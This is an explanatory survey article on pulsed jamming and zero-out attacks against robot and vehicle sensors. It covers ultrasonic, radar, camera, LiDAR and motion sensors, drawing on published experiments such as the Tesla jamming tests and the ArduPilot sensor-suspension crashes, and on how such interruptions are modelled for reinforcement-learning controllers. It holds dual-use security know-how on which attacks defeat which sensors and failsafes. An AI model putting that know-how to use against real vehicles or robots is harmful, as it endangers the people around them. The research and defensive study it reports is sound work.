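# Pulsed denial-of-service and zero-out attacks on robot sensor readings

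## How a robot uses sensor readings, and what it means to interrupt them

A robot's controller acts on its sensor readings. In a pulsed denial-of-service attack, someone interferes with the sensors in bursts, so the controller repeatedly loses the true readings for a moment and then gets them back. In a zero-out attack, or black-out, the controller receives zeros in place of the missing readings. Researchers have studied attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and robot arms.

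The attacker does not need to break into the robot's software. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who cannot change a vehicle's settings or install programs on it, but can alter its surroundings or interfere with its sensors. That can be enough because a sensor converts whatever physical signal reaches it, true or false, and the controller cannot authenticate the result, a point Barua and Al Faruque (2022) make in *Sensor Security*.

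### One control step

Imagine a small delivery robot rolling down a hospital corridor. Ten times a second, it goes through the same cycle.

At a given moment the robot is two metres from a parked trolley, moving slowly, a little left of centre. This true situation is the state, $s_t$. The robot can't access the state directly, so it relies on a range sensor, which sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. In most sensors, according to Barua and Al Faruque, a sensing structure picks up the physical signal, a transducer turns it into an electrical one, and then amplifiers, filters and a digital converter turn that into a number. The number (say, 2.03 metres) is the observation, $o_t$.

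A single observation is noisy, so the controller combines it with what earlier observations lead it to expect. The result is the state estimate, $\hat{s}_t$. A policy, which may be a handful of rules or a neural network, turns the estimate into an action, $a_t$, such as "keep going" or "steer left". The motors carry out the action, the robot moves, and there is a new state to measure:

$$s_t \to o_t \to \hat{s}_t \to a_t \to s_{t+1}$$

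Real machines often run this loop much faster. A later survey, also labelled *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), gives 400 cycles a second for the loop that keeps a drone stable under PX4, a common autopilot program. Half a second without true readings covers five steps for the delivery robot and 200 for the drone.

Suppose the controller's estimate is 2.0 metres and it moves 30% of the way towards each new reading. If one reading comes back as zero, the estimate drops to 1.4 metres. True readings then return, and each one removes 30% of the remaining error, which falls from 60 centimetres to 42, then 29. It takes six true readings, more than half a second, to get the error below 10 centimetres. Five zeros in a row would pull the estimate down to about 34 centimetres, leaving aside the robot's own motion.

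A filter of this sort therefore reduces the effect of a brief fault but fails to correct a long one. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in vehicles, which often use Kalman filters (a standard method for weighing each reading against a prediction) to correct passing errors. Many of the attacks they survey work only if the attacker can sustain the error over consecutive frames.

A false reading can also have a lasting effect on where the robot goes. Suppose the delivery robot's policy is to steer left whenever the estimated distance falls below 1.5 metres. The single zero triggers that turn, and by the time the estimate has recovered, the robot's sensor faces the wall. Its readings are now true, but the robot is somewhere it would not otherwise have been. Xu and colleagues call this kind of knock-on effect a "multi-round" attack path. In one of their examples, false motion readings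 make a camera compensate for movement that never happened, which blurs the image and causes the vehicle to misclassify an object in it.

The effect of a zero also depends on the software that receives it. One program interprets a range of zero as the trolley touching the bumper and stops the robot. Another uses zero for "no echo", so it treats the corridor as clear and the robot carries on. A zero from a gyroscope means that the robot is not turning. All of these values also occur in normal operation, which makes a false zero harder to recognise.

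### When the policy is learned

Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one with reinforcement learning. In training, the robot (or a simulated copy) tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, after each step. The delivery robot might receive +1 for every metre it moves towards the ward and −10 for a collision. The return is the total reward over one run.

Experiments on learned policies usually report damage as a fall in return. This is convenient, but very different behaviours can earn the same return. With the rewards above, a robot that never moves earns a return of 0, and so does one that travels ten metres and then hits someone.

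The Q-value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the return the robot can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on (later rewards usually count for a little less). A deep Q-network, or DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues described in 2015, is a neural network that estimates these values. It takes in the observation and puts out one number for each action on a fixed list, and the robot takes the action with the highest number. Training moves each estimate towards the target

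$$r_t + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1}, a),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward just received and $\gamma$, a number slightly below one, discounts the future.

A DQN that receives an image of zeros still outputs a number for every action, and the robot still takes the action with the highest number. There is no output for "no valid reading" unless the designers add one. The effect of an interruption also depends on when it happens, because a wrong choice matters much more at some moments than at others. For example, the Q-values of "straight" and "slightly left" may be almost equal in an empty corridor, but not at the top of a staircase.

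One image cannot show how fast anything is moving. Mnih and colleagues therefore stacked the four most recent frames into a single input, and many later systems do the same. Stacking gives the policy a short memory, but it also keeps a blank frame in the input for four decisions in a row. An attacker who blanks every fourth frame interrupts only a quarter of the observations, yet every input the network receives contains a blank. Each input still holds three true frames, and a network could in principle recover position and speed from them. Whether it does so probably depends on whether its training included any gaps.

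Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, list three signals that a learning system exchanges with its environment, all open to attack: rewards, observations and action commands. They note that most earlier studies looked at attackers who falsify these signals, and few at attackers who block them.

### Blocking a reading and faking one

Security researchers distinguish between jamming and spoofing. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines jamming as using interference to degrade or disable a sensor, and spoofing as feeding it a false but physically plausible signal. Spoofing is more precise because an attacker can make a nonexistent car appear in a particular lane, while jamming can only degrade or block real readings.

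Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their catalogue of 103 possible attacks because they consider it crude and easy to detect, and they note that countermeasures already exist for several sensors. This seems fair for a jammer that runs for minutes, but less convincing for one that runs for a few frames at a time, because there is much less to detect. Detection also helps only if the robot has a detector installed.

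The line between the two is also blurry in the hardware. Every sensor has an operating region, where its output follows its input, and a saturation region, where the output goes flat. Barua and Al Faruque explain that a false signal can steer the reading within the operating region, while a stronger one can push the sensor into saturation. Nobody can then recover the exact input from the output. Whether the controller receives zeros, a value stuck at maximum or random numbers, it gets no true observation. The word "interruption" covers all three, however the attacker caused them.

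An attacker can also target the link that carries a sensor's data. A survey by Li and colleagues describes a 2023 experiment in which Jang and colleagues used electromagnetic interference to corrupt the communication between a drone's motion sensor and its flight controller, and the system failed. In another experiment in the survey, laser-scanner data that arrived a single frame late cut the accuracy of a 3D object-detection system by 88.5%.

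In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) report that earlier researchers classified attacks by whether they hit the sensor or its connection. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen reject this scheme, mainly because it ends up sorting attacks by medium (light, sound or electromagnetic waves). The distinction is still useful for defence because cryptography can protect a digital message on its way to the controller, but cannot ensure that the physical measurement in it is correct.

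An attacker can jam or spoof, at the sensor or on the link, either continuously or in pulses. Zhang and colleagues describe a pulsed attack called SLAP, which uses a projector to fool a car's camera. Its designers switched the projection on and off in short bursts to evade anomaly-detection software.

### Where the term comes from

The term "pulsing denial-of-service" comes from computer networking. The usual denial-of-service attack is a flood, in which the attacker sends so much traffic that legitimate users cannot get through. Floods work, but they are easy to notice. In 2001 the company Asta Networks reported machines on a research network that sent short bursts instead. Luo and Chang (2005) named the method and analyzed it formally in *On a New Class of Pulsing Denial-of-Service Attacks and the Defense*.

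The attack exploits TCP, the protocol that governs much of the traffic on the internet. A TCP sender keeps a "congestion window", the number of packets it may have in transit at once. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the window, then slowly grows it back. After heavier losses, it cuts the window to one packet and waits. A burst of attack traffic briefly overfills a router, packets drop, and every affected sender slows down. The attacker can then stop sending while the senders recover.

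The arithmetic for the halving case is short. Let $W_n$ be the window just before pulse $n$, and let $g$ be the amount the sender regains between two pulses. Then

$$W_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}W_n + g.$$

If the window settles, it settles at $W = 2g$, regardless of its starting size. Luo and Chang calculated that an ordinary TCP connection would reach that size in fewer than ten pulses. They also noted that if the gap between pulses shrinks to zero, the attack becomes a flood.

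The attacks did a lot of damage for the amount of traffic they sent. In their simulations, three attacks that averaged about 1.2 megabits per second on a 10-megabit link cut legitimate traffic by 57%, 61% and 76%, and the one with the lowest average did the most harm. On a physical test network, attacks averaging between 1 and 2 megabits per second cut it by 24% to 54%. Two years earlier, Kuzmanovic and Knightly's *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks* (2003) reported a related attack over the internet, which averaged 0.9 megabits per second and slowed the victim's connection from 9.8 megabits per second to 1.2. Radware's *DNSBomb Pulsing DoS Attack* (2024) describes a newer version of the idea from researchers at Tsinghua University.

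Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the term to learning robots and wrote an interrupted observation as the true state plus noise. The analogy is natural, but some of what made the network attack work does not apply to robots.

Networks and robots differ mainly in what multiplies the damage from a short interruption. In a network, it is TCP's slowdown rule, a public standard that nearly every sender follows, so an attacker can work out the effect in advance. Robots have no shared rule like this. If a short interruption does lasting harm to a robot, the cause is something particular to that robot, such as a slow filter, a stack of old frames, or a wrong turn. Some parts of a robot reduce the damage instead, as the Kalman filter does when it absorbs a brief fault. The finding that a few pulses can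 do great damage at low average effort is about TCP, and researchers would have to show it separately for each robot controller.

A pulsed attack on a network evades monitors that count traffic because its average volume is low. A pulsed attack on sensors interrupts only a small share of time steps, but the controller receives every bad reading directly. A simple check can easily catch a run of exact zeros from a sensor whose readings normally jitter. However, lost sensor readings are harder to recover than lost network traffic. TCP resends missing packets, so a web page still arrives late, whereas a robot cannot go back and observe a moment that has passed.

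### Kinds of evidence

Tests on real sensors show whether a physical signal can change a reading. In one well-known set, reported on the project page for USSLab's *Securing Sensors of Self-Driving Vehicles*, researchers jammed and spoofed the sensors of a Tesla Model S in the laboratory and outdoors. These tests reveal less about how a changed reading affects the vehicle, because most vehicles combine several sensors, and an object an attacker removes from the laser scan may still be visible to the camera. Zhang and colleagues found that of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, researchers had tested only 4 against a system that combines sensors.

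Mathematical proofs cover every system that meets their assumptions. They can establish, for example, how often readings may go missing before the error in the state estimate grows without limit. But a proof that assumes readings go missing at random does not automatically apply when an attacker chooses the timing.

In simulation, researchers can run the same task thousands of times, with and without interruptions, to find the moments when a robot is most vulnerable. But the simulated interruption is a line of code that overwrites a number, so it cannot show whether a real signal would produce that number in a real sensor. Tests on physical robots include the motors, delays and emergency stops that simulations tend to simplify. These tests are slow and expensive, though, and a result from a few dozen runs on one robot arm may not hold for a different arm, let alone a drone.

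## Tests on real sensors: what an injected signal does to the reading

The Tesla tests on USSLab's project page come from Yan, Xu and Liu's *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They attacked the car's ultrasonic, radar and camera sensors and recorded each sensor's readings while a false signal was reaching it and, in a few cases, what the car did.

### Ultrasonic sensors

An ultrasonic parking sensor works like the delivery robot's range sensor, with pulses of sound too high for people to hear. It converts the delay $t$ of the echo into a distance,

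$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}ct,$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound. An echo after 10 milliseconds means an obstacle about 1.7 metres away. The same membrane sends the pulse and picks up the echo, so the sensor is deaf for a moment while the membrane stops ringing. After that, the first sound louder than a threshold counts as the echo.

Yan and colleagues jammed eight sensor models in the laboratory: six bare ranging modules, an aftermarket car sensor and a carmaker's complete parking system. Before the jamming, each could detect a real obstacle in front of it. Under steady ultrasonic noise, some sensors reported zero distance, meaning an obstacle within 10 centimetres, while others reported maximum distance, meaning nothing was there.

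The two outputs come from two ways of setting the threshold. Suppose the real echo has a loudness of 30, in arbitrary units, and the jamming noise 50. A sensor with a fixed threshold of 10 registers the noise as an echo as soon as its membrane stops ringing. An echo with almost no delay means an obstacle almost touching the bumper, so the sensor outputs zero. Other sensors have an adaptive threshold, which rises when the background is loud. Jamming noise lasts for the whole listening period, so the circuit treats it as background and raises the threshold to, say, 60. Both the noise and the real echo are now below the threshold, so the sensor reports a clear path.

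When jammed, a robot with a fixed threshold would stop for no reason, while one with an adaptive threshold would drive into the obstacle. Suppressing noise with an adaptive threshold is probably better in ordinary use, but it is more dangerous under jamming. In the slides for their conference talk, *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and Xu ask which of the two outputs a jammed car should act on, but do not answer.

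The team then tested four cars outdoors: an Audi Q3, a Volkswagen Tiguan, a Ford Fiesta and a Tesla Model S. All four stopped detecting the obstacle, and none sounded an alarm. Yan and colleagues believe that the sensors were reporting maximum distance, though they inferred this from the cars' behaviour. Each time the jamming started, the Tesla's screen switched from the distance display to a default page about tyre pressure. A driver might notice the change but would be unlikely to take it as a warning.

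The Tesla was also tested while parking itself and while using Summon, which moved the car with nobody inside. Under strong jamming, the car ignored the obstacle and drove into it in both modes. In one demonstration the obstacle was the jammer, which stopped working when the car hit it. A weaker jammer had to be much closer to have this effect. These were the only tests in the study in which an interrupted reading led to a collision.

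All of these tests used continuous jamming, and pulsed jamming might not produce the same output. According to the researchers, an adaptive threshold rises because the noise fills the whole listening period. A burst that filled only part of that period might register as an echo instead, so a sensor that reports no obstacle under continuous noise could report a phantom one under short bursts.

Their spoofing tests fit this idea. The team sent brief false echoes, which had to arrive after the ringing stopped and before the real echo, because the sensor uses only the first echo. Cars vary the timing of their pulses, so the team couldn't predict the right moment and sent false echoes repeatedly. By trial and error, they produced a few regular patterns, such as a distance that swung between near and far, and made obstacles appear in an empty space. In most cases, though, the false echoes disturbed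 the readings at random.

### Radar and cameras

For the radar test, Yan and colleagues parked the Tesla a few metres from a cart full of instruments, which the dashboard displayed as a car. The displayed car vanished as soon as they switched on a jamming signal and came back when they switched it off. They repeated this many times, with different signals and with Autopilot on and off, and always got the same result. "When there's jamming, the 'car' disappears, and there's no warning," Xu told WIRED, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Hack Tesla S's Autopilot System*.

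The radar result is the study's most useful one for understanding pulsed attacks, because the reading disappeared when the signal was on and returned when it stopped. Both the Tesla and the cart stood still, so the test doesn't show how a moving car would respond. The researchers attacked one type of sensor at a time, so the Tesla's camera was presumably working normally when the displayed car vanished. Either the software relied mainly on radar for that display, or the camera didn't recognise an instrument cart as a car, but the test doesn't show which.

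Spoofing the radar was harder because it spends much more time idle than measuring, so a false signal rarely arrives at the right moment. The team saw the displayed car's distance change periodically, but they say they noticed this by chance while adjusting the signal.

With cameras, the usual effect of an attack is saturation, which Barua and Al Faruque trace to the limited power supply of a sensor's electronics. A pixel typically reports brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and can go no higher. If $x$ is the true brightness and $a$ is the light an attacker adds, the pixel reports

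$$y = \min(x + a,\ 255).$$

Suppose a pixel on a dark tyre has a true brightness of 40, and one on the grey road beside it has 90. If the attacker adds 100 to both, they read 140 and 190, and the tyre still stands out. If the attacker adds 300, both read 255, the maximum, and no later processing can recover the difference between tyre and road from that frame.

Yan and colleagues saturated a camera both partially and completely. A bright lamp pointed at a test board in front of the camera hid the middle of the image, and pointing the lamp at the lens turned the whole image white. A laser aimed into the lens blinded the camera for about three seconds. A longer exposure at close range burned a permanent dark line into the image, which can be repaired only by replacing the image chip. An infrared lamp had no effect, probably because the camera had a filter that blocked it. The team did not test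 how a car would drive with the affected images.

A saturated camera image is white, whereas a zero-out is black, which is worth remembering when researchers model every interrupted reading as zeros.

A year earlier, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015), in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, tested a commercial driver-assistance camera indoors. In one test, they played dashcam footage to it on a tablet while a simulator fed it a speed of 130 km/h. The system detected the vehicle ahead. When they shone a laser at the lens, the display went blank, as it does on an empty road.

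A camera adjusts its exposure and gain (how strongly it amplifies the light it collects) step by step, so a sudden light overexposes the image until the adjustments catch up. Petit and colleagues also argue that an attacker could exploit this delay with bursts of light, which would be harder to detect than a steady beam. For the lights that had a measurable effect, the disturbance lasted between about 0.4 and 6 seconds. With the laser, the camera never recovered while the beam was on.

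In the trial the paper describes in detail, the light stayed on for about five seconds, and the image returned to normal 0.3 seconds after the light went off. At ten cycles a second, the delivery robot would get three more bad observations after the attack stopped. For very short bursts, this recovery delay could cause much of the total damage. But each trial switched the light on only once, so the experiment didn't measure whether the delays add up over a series of bursts.

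Room lighting made a large difference to the simpler blinding attack. In a bright room, most of the lamps barely changed the image.

### What the equipment costs

The equipment that Yan and colleagues call "off-the-shelf" varies widely in price. The parts for the ultrasonic attack cost a few tens of dollars, according to the slides by Liu and colleagues. The radar attack needed laboratory instruments, including a signal generator that Infosecurity Magazine priced at $90,000. To use the radar attack on the road, an attacker would have to drive near the target with the equipment in another car. The magazine also quotes Xu as saying that the attacks "actually require some skills" and that the findings were not meant to tell people to avoid Autopilot.

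Petit and colleagues put the cost of their hardware at under $60. That figure seems to leave out the laboratory pulse generators they used in one test, so repeating all their work would cost more.

These attacks also have limited range. Ultrasound and lamplight weaken quickly with distance. A laser carries further, but the attacker has to keep a thin beam on a lens a few millimetres wide while the vehicle moves. Petit and colleagues expected their results to hold outdoors but acknowledged that aiming would be a serious difficulty.

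### LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance much as an ultrasonic sensor does, but with laser light instead of sound. It fires pulses in many directions and assembles the results into a point cloud. If no light comes back from some direction, the LiDAR records nothing there. This is common, because transparent objects and anything out of range return no usable light. If an attacker erases a car from a scan, the result can therefore look like a scan of an empty road.

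Petit and colleagues added points to a LiDAR's scan by sending back delayed copies of its own pulses. The LiDAR faced a wall one metre away, and the copies created fake walls at 20 metres and beyond, while the real wall stayed in the scan. Delays in the team's circuits kept them from placing fakes any closer. The LiDAR's tracking software classified the fakes as large unknown objects, and sometimes as cars, but it couldn't follow them consistently and gave one fake wall three new identity numbers in under half a second. The team suggest that enough fakes could crowd real objects out of the tracker, which can hold 65 objects, but they didn't test this.

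More recent work has focused on removing points. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks a moving vehicle and keeps a laser on its LiDAR. The system could disrupt the readings at 60 km/h. The removal attack also worked on newer LiDARs that mark their own pulses to tell them from false ones. *ATLAS*, a set of LiDAR security tests published in 2026, cites the 2025 paper's result that disrupting a narrow slice of the scan can erase every point on a distant vehicle.

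That largely answers the objection that LiDAR attacks work only on a bench. The evidence about driving is more limited. Sato and colleagues tried the removal attack on a vehicle running self-driving software at 5 km/h, at night, on a closed private road. They had good safety reasons for this, but a vehicle has far more time to recover at 5 km/h than at 60 km/h.

A short gap in the LiDAR data may also do little harm. In the attack paths that Zhang and colleagues compiled, removing an object from the scan leads to a collision only if the attacker does it with high continuity, close to a moving target. Attacks on localisation, where the vehicle uses LiDAR to work out its own position, need only medium continuity to make the vehicle drift. If that is right, pulses are better suited to pushing a robot off course than to hiding an obstacle from it.

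The part of the LiDAR that the attacker reaches determines whether the damage ends when the signal does. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malicious software inside LiDARs, reviews earlier work and describes the effects of jamming and blinding as ending when the interference ends. But Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *PhantomLiDAR*, where they aimed electromagnetic interference at five commercial LiDARs. The interference caused distance errors of up to 10 centimetres, missing points, false points, and a complete shutdown.

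The shutdown comes from a safety feature. A LiDAR monitors its own temperature, voltage and motor, partly because a stuck laser could injure someone's eyes. It keeps running in a warning state if a fault is minor, but switches itself off if the fault is serious. Jin and colleagues used interference to disturb the monitoring circuits, so that a healthy LiDAR detected a serious fault. Two of the models shut down and stayed off after the interference ended, until someone restarted them by hand. On a robot with one of these LiDARs, a temporary signal could disable the sensor for the rest of the run.

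### Motion sensors and their data links

Drones and many other robots rely on accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. Both usually contain a tiny structure that moves when the robot does. Sound at the right pitch can shake that structure, making the sensor report movement that never happened.

Most researchers have tested signal injection on components or small devices. The earlier acoustic attacks listed in *Banshee* (2026) used speakers against drone controllers, smartphones and a toy car. *Banshee* itself targets the gimbal of a commercial drone, the motorised mount that keeps its camera steady. Sound made the gimbal correct for motion that had not occurred, which turned the camera in a direction the attacker could choose. The drone's tracking software still received real images, but it could lose its target or start following a different one.

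In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) use a single false command to stop a motion sensor from measuring. The sensor chip receives commands over the same wires that carry its readings, and it cannot check who sent them. The false command is an ordinary one that puts the chip into a power-saving mode, and the chip stays in that mode after the attacker has gone.

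They write the observation that reaches the controller roughly as

$$o^{a}_t = (1-\gamma_t)\,o_t + \gamma_t\,r_t,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is 1 during the interruption and 0 otherwise, and $r_t$ is whatever replaces the true reading. The replacement may be a constant (default data), random values (erroneous data) or the last true reading repeated (stale data). The controller may also receive nothing at all, which they call absent data.

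To see which of these happens in practice, they suspended four motion-sensor chips in flight controllers lying on a table:

- On the first chip, the accelerometer went silent and the gyroscope repeated a constant close to zero.
- The second reported an acceleration of about 14 times gravity on every axis and a rotation of about five turns a second. The autopilot accepted these values and calculated that the motionless controller was flipping over.
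- The third sent nothing, and the autopilot stopped updating its state estimate.
- The fourth sent default values and also slowed the state estimate from 400 updates a second to 100.

The team classified every response as either absent or default data. None of the chips repeated its last true reading, and only some of the default values were near zero. One chip's output indicated violent spinning, a case an engineer would miss by testing a robot only with zeros.

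The researchers then simulated a drone flying a straight course under ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot. They interrupted the motion data for one second and ran each type of interruption 11 times.

| What the controller received | Failsafe triggered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Last true reading, repeated | 11 of 11 runs | All landed safely |
| A constant | 11 of 11 runs | All crashed |
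| Random values | 3 of 11 runs | 8 crashed, 3 finished the flight |
| Nothing | 0 of 11 runs | All crashed |

In the runs with no data, the drone hit the ground about 4.2 seconds after the interruption began. The true readings had returned more than three seconds earlier, but the drone couldn't recover. This is some of the clearest evidence that a short interruption can do lasting harm to a robot, although it comes from one simulated drone with one autopilot.

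No failsafe triggered in these runs, probably because of how ArduPilot schedules its work. Erba and colleagues found that its main loop, which manages 81 tasks including the crash check, waits for new motion data before continuing. When the data stops, the tasks stop too. With constant values, the loop kept running and the failsafe triggered after about 1.2 seconds, close to its built-in one-second minimum but too late to save the drone.

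In the simulator, the researchers also trained a program with reinforcement learning to decide at each step whether to interrupt the motion data. It learned to pull the drone left or right of its course with a series of interruptions, without triggering the failsafe. These timed, repeated interruptions are a pulsed attack, but the program received the drone's exact position, speed, orientation and motor speeds at every step. An attacker on the ground would have to estimate most of that from a distance.

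Erba and colleagues made a small hovering drone crash by suspending its motion sensor, but they did not use radio interference to bring down a flying drone. They tested the interference only on a bench, with a small computer standing in for the flight controller. There, it changed a chip's settings by altering a command that the computer was sending to the chip. A flight controller spends most of its time requesting readings, so an attacker would probably have fewer commands to corrupt.

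### The record outside laboratories

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a public alert about the acoustic attacks. *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017) lists 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers as possibly vulnerable to sound. (MEMS refers to the microscopic moving parts in these chips.) The alert warns that sound could disable a sensor or, in the worst case, let an attacker control its output well enough to gain some control over the device that uses it. Four of the five manufacturers confirmed the flaws.

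The alert is based on a report from researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of South Carolina, and it describes no attack on a device in use. CISA also says that the danger depends on how the device is built and what it does with the readings, and that an attacker would probably have to be close by. Analog Devices, one of the manufacturers, argued that reliable operation "should be expected" when engineers manage the mounting, filtering and data processing properly. That may be true, but it leaves the protection to whoever builds the robot, and a buyer can't easily check their work.

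Sensors also fail on the road without any attacker. Yan and colleagues cite a fatal crash in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck that its sensors had not reliably detected. Deliberate interference also happens in the field, most visibly in the jamming of satellite navigation in war zones, though that usually covers a whole area for long periods.

Neither CISA's alert nor the experiments on cars, LiDARs and drones document a pulsed attack on the sensors of a robot in service. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because a sensor may work normally again after a short burst. An investigator might then find only a few strange values in the log, and would have good reason to suspect a loose cable first.

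## Writing an interrupted reading as noise added to the true state

To simulate an interruption, researchers need a formula for what the controller receives. In 2020, Yang and colleagues used a very simple one:

$$\text{noisy\_s}_t = s_t + \text{noise}(t)$$

The formula adds noise to the state, but the attack changes only what the policy observes. Jamming the delivery robot's range sensor doesn't move a trolley 1.5 metres away. Simulators often give the policy the true state as its observation, so the formula can use one symbol for both. Because an attack on the sensor leaves the state unchanged, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks on observations from attacks on the environment. Unlike a shove, a false observation affects the robot's future only if it changes a decision.

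### Three formulas for the same interruption

The 2020 formula doesn't show when an interruption happens. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already written the timing as a separate term:

$$\bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

Here $b_t$ is a switch, $\delta_t$ is the error the attacker adds when the switch is on, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of steps the attacker may interrupt. In this attack, $\delta_t$ is a small change calculated to mislead the neural network, never a zero-out. The attacker tries to choose the switches and errors that minimize the robot's return. Finding the exact best choice is hard because a run of $L$ steps has $2^L$ patterns of switches. Even with exactly 40 interruptions in 200 steps, there are about $10^{42}$ patterns.

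The third formula comes from Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*:

$$x'_t = i_t\,\mathcal{I}(x_t) + (1-i_t)\,x_t$$

Here $i_t$ is the interference label (0 or 1) and $\mathcal{I}(x_t)$ is the replacement reading. Erba and colleagues used the same equation, with different letters, for suspended motion sensors.

A little algebra turns the third formula into the other two:

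$$x'_t = x_t + i_t\,\big(\mathcal{I}(x_t) - x_t\big)$$

The label $i_t$ is Lin and colleagues' switch $b_t$, and the difference $\mathcal{I}(x_t) - x_t$ is their error $\delta_t$. Multiplying the two gives $\text{noise}(t)$. Any false reading can be written as the true reading plus noise, because the noise is the difference between them. The additive formula therefore does not determine how severe an attack is. Severity depends on what researchers assume about the size and timing of the noise.

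A single label also switches every sensor on or off together. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, gave each data channel its own switch. If the attacker can reach all the channels, their formula for sensor readings becomes

$$\tilde{y}_t = y_t - S_t\,(y_t - y_\tau),$$

where $y_\tau$ is the last reading that arrived and $S_t$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each blocked channel and a 0 for the rest. For a robot with a range sensor, a speed sensor and a compass, a diagonal of (1, 0, 0) means that the attacker blocks only the range sensor. This fits the tests on real sensors better, because most of them attacked one sensor at a time.

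### The noise in a zero-out

In a zero-out, the replacement $\mathcal{I}(x_t)$ is zero, so

$$\text{noise}(t) = -s_t.$$

The noise from a zero-out is the negative of the reading it cancels, so it is −1.5 metres when the trolley is at 1.5 metres and −0.3 metres when the trolley is at 0.3 metres. Engineers usually assume that sensor noise averages zero and does not depend on the state. A zero-out violates both assumptions, which the standard Kalman filter relies on.

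Teixeira and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel the true reading without knowing it, even though that reading appears in their formula. The attacker blocks the channel, so the true value is lost and the controller's software supplies a value in its place.

They also say that a denial-of-service attack should properly be modeled as the absence of data, but they used the last received reading because their equations accept only numbers. A neural network also needs a number in every input. A simulation that supplies a number at every step can't reproduce the failure of Erba and colleagues' simulated drone, where missing data stopped the autopilot's main loop.

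### Other replacements

Researchers also simulate several other kinds of false reading. In the table, the delivery robot is 1.5 metres from the trolley and approaching it at 0.5 metres a second. Its sensor takes ten readings a second and has a limit of 2 metres.

| Type | What the controller receives | Noise in the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-out | 0 m | −1.5 m |
| White-out (maximum value) | 2 m | +0.5 m |
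| Frozen frame | 1.55 m, the previous reading | +0.05 m |
| Shuffled values | 0.5 m, if distance and speed swap places | −1.0 m |
| Gaussian noise | 1.5 m plus a random number | Different at every step |
| Adversarial noise | 1.2 m or 1.8 m, with a limit of 0.3 | −0.3 m or +0.3 m |

A frozen frame is harmless while nothing moves, but otherwise its error grows with time. After five frozen steps, the robot in the example is 25 centimetres closer to the trolley than its reading shows.

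Shuffling appears in the 2020 algorithm by Yang and colleagues, who describe the result as random observations. Shuffling rearranges the true values, so the total magnitude of the observation stays the same. A check on that magnitude would miss the change, but a check on each sensor's usual range might catch it.

Gaussian noise is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. In the 2021 experiments, Yang and colleagues gave it the same variance as all the recorded states, so if recorded distances typically vary by half a metre, the error does too. Even with this much noise, a reading still contains some information, and a controller can average several readings to get closer to the truth, which it can't do with a run of zeros.

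Adversarial noise comes from the fast gradient sign method, which uses the network's internal parameters to find which direction to change each input. The 2020 version moves each number up or down by 0.3.

### Why guarantees for small errors don't cover a zero-out

Much of the theory about attacked observations assumes a bounded perturbation. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, describe the usual version, in which the false observation $\hat{s}$ has to satisfy

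$$\|s - \hat{s}\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The left side measures the size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed limit. With $p = \infty$, the most common choice, the size is the largest change to any single number in the observation. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance between the true observation and the false one.

For a zero-out, $\hat{s} = 0$ and the condition becomes $\|s\|_p \le \epsilon$, so the guarantee applies only if the true reading was already close to zero. Researchers often test small limits. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating the reliability of trained policies, includes tests with limits of 0.03 and 0.06. If those were metres, zeroing a true reading of 1.5 metres would produce an error 25 times the larger limit. In the example above, a single frozen frame would stay within that limit, but two in a row would exceed it.

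The 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues includes a guarantee of this type, called CLEVER-Q, for controllers that choose the action with the highest Q-value. For each alternative action $a$, let $g_a$ be the gap between the best Q-value and that action's Q-value, and let $L_a$ be the fastest that this gap can change as the observation changes. The best action stays the same for any perturbation no larger than

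$$\beta = \min_a \frac{g_a}{L_a}.$$

Suppose "straight" has a Q-value of 5.0 and "left" has 4.4, and the gap can change by at most 2 for each unit of change in the observation. Then $\beta = 0.6/2 = 0.3$, and an error of up to 0.3 can't change the choice. We can't tell from the theorem whether an error of 1.5 would. In practice, $\beta$ is an estimate, because the researchers have to find $L_a$ by sampling. Their scores on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole, ranged from about 0.05 to 0.25.

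CartPole is also an exception to the rule that a zero-out is a large change. Its observation consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. All four are close to zero when the pole is balanced upright and the cart is at rest in the middle. A zero-out at that moment changes almost nothing and may well fall within the guarantee. If the pole is falling, the controller receives the same zeros, which describe a perfectly balanced pole.

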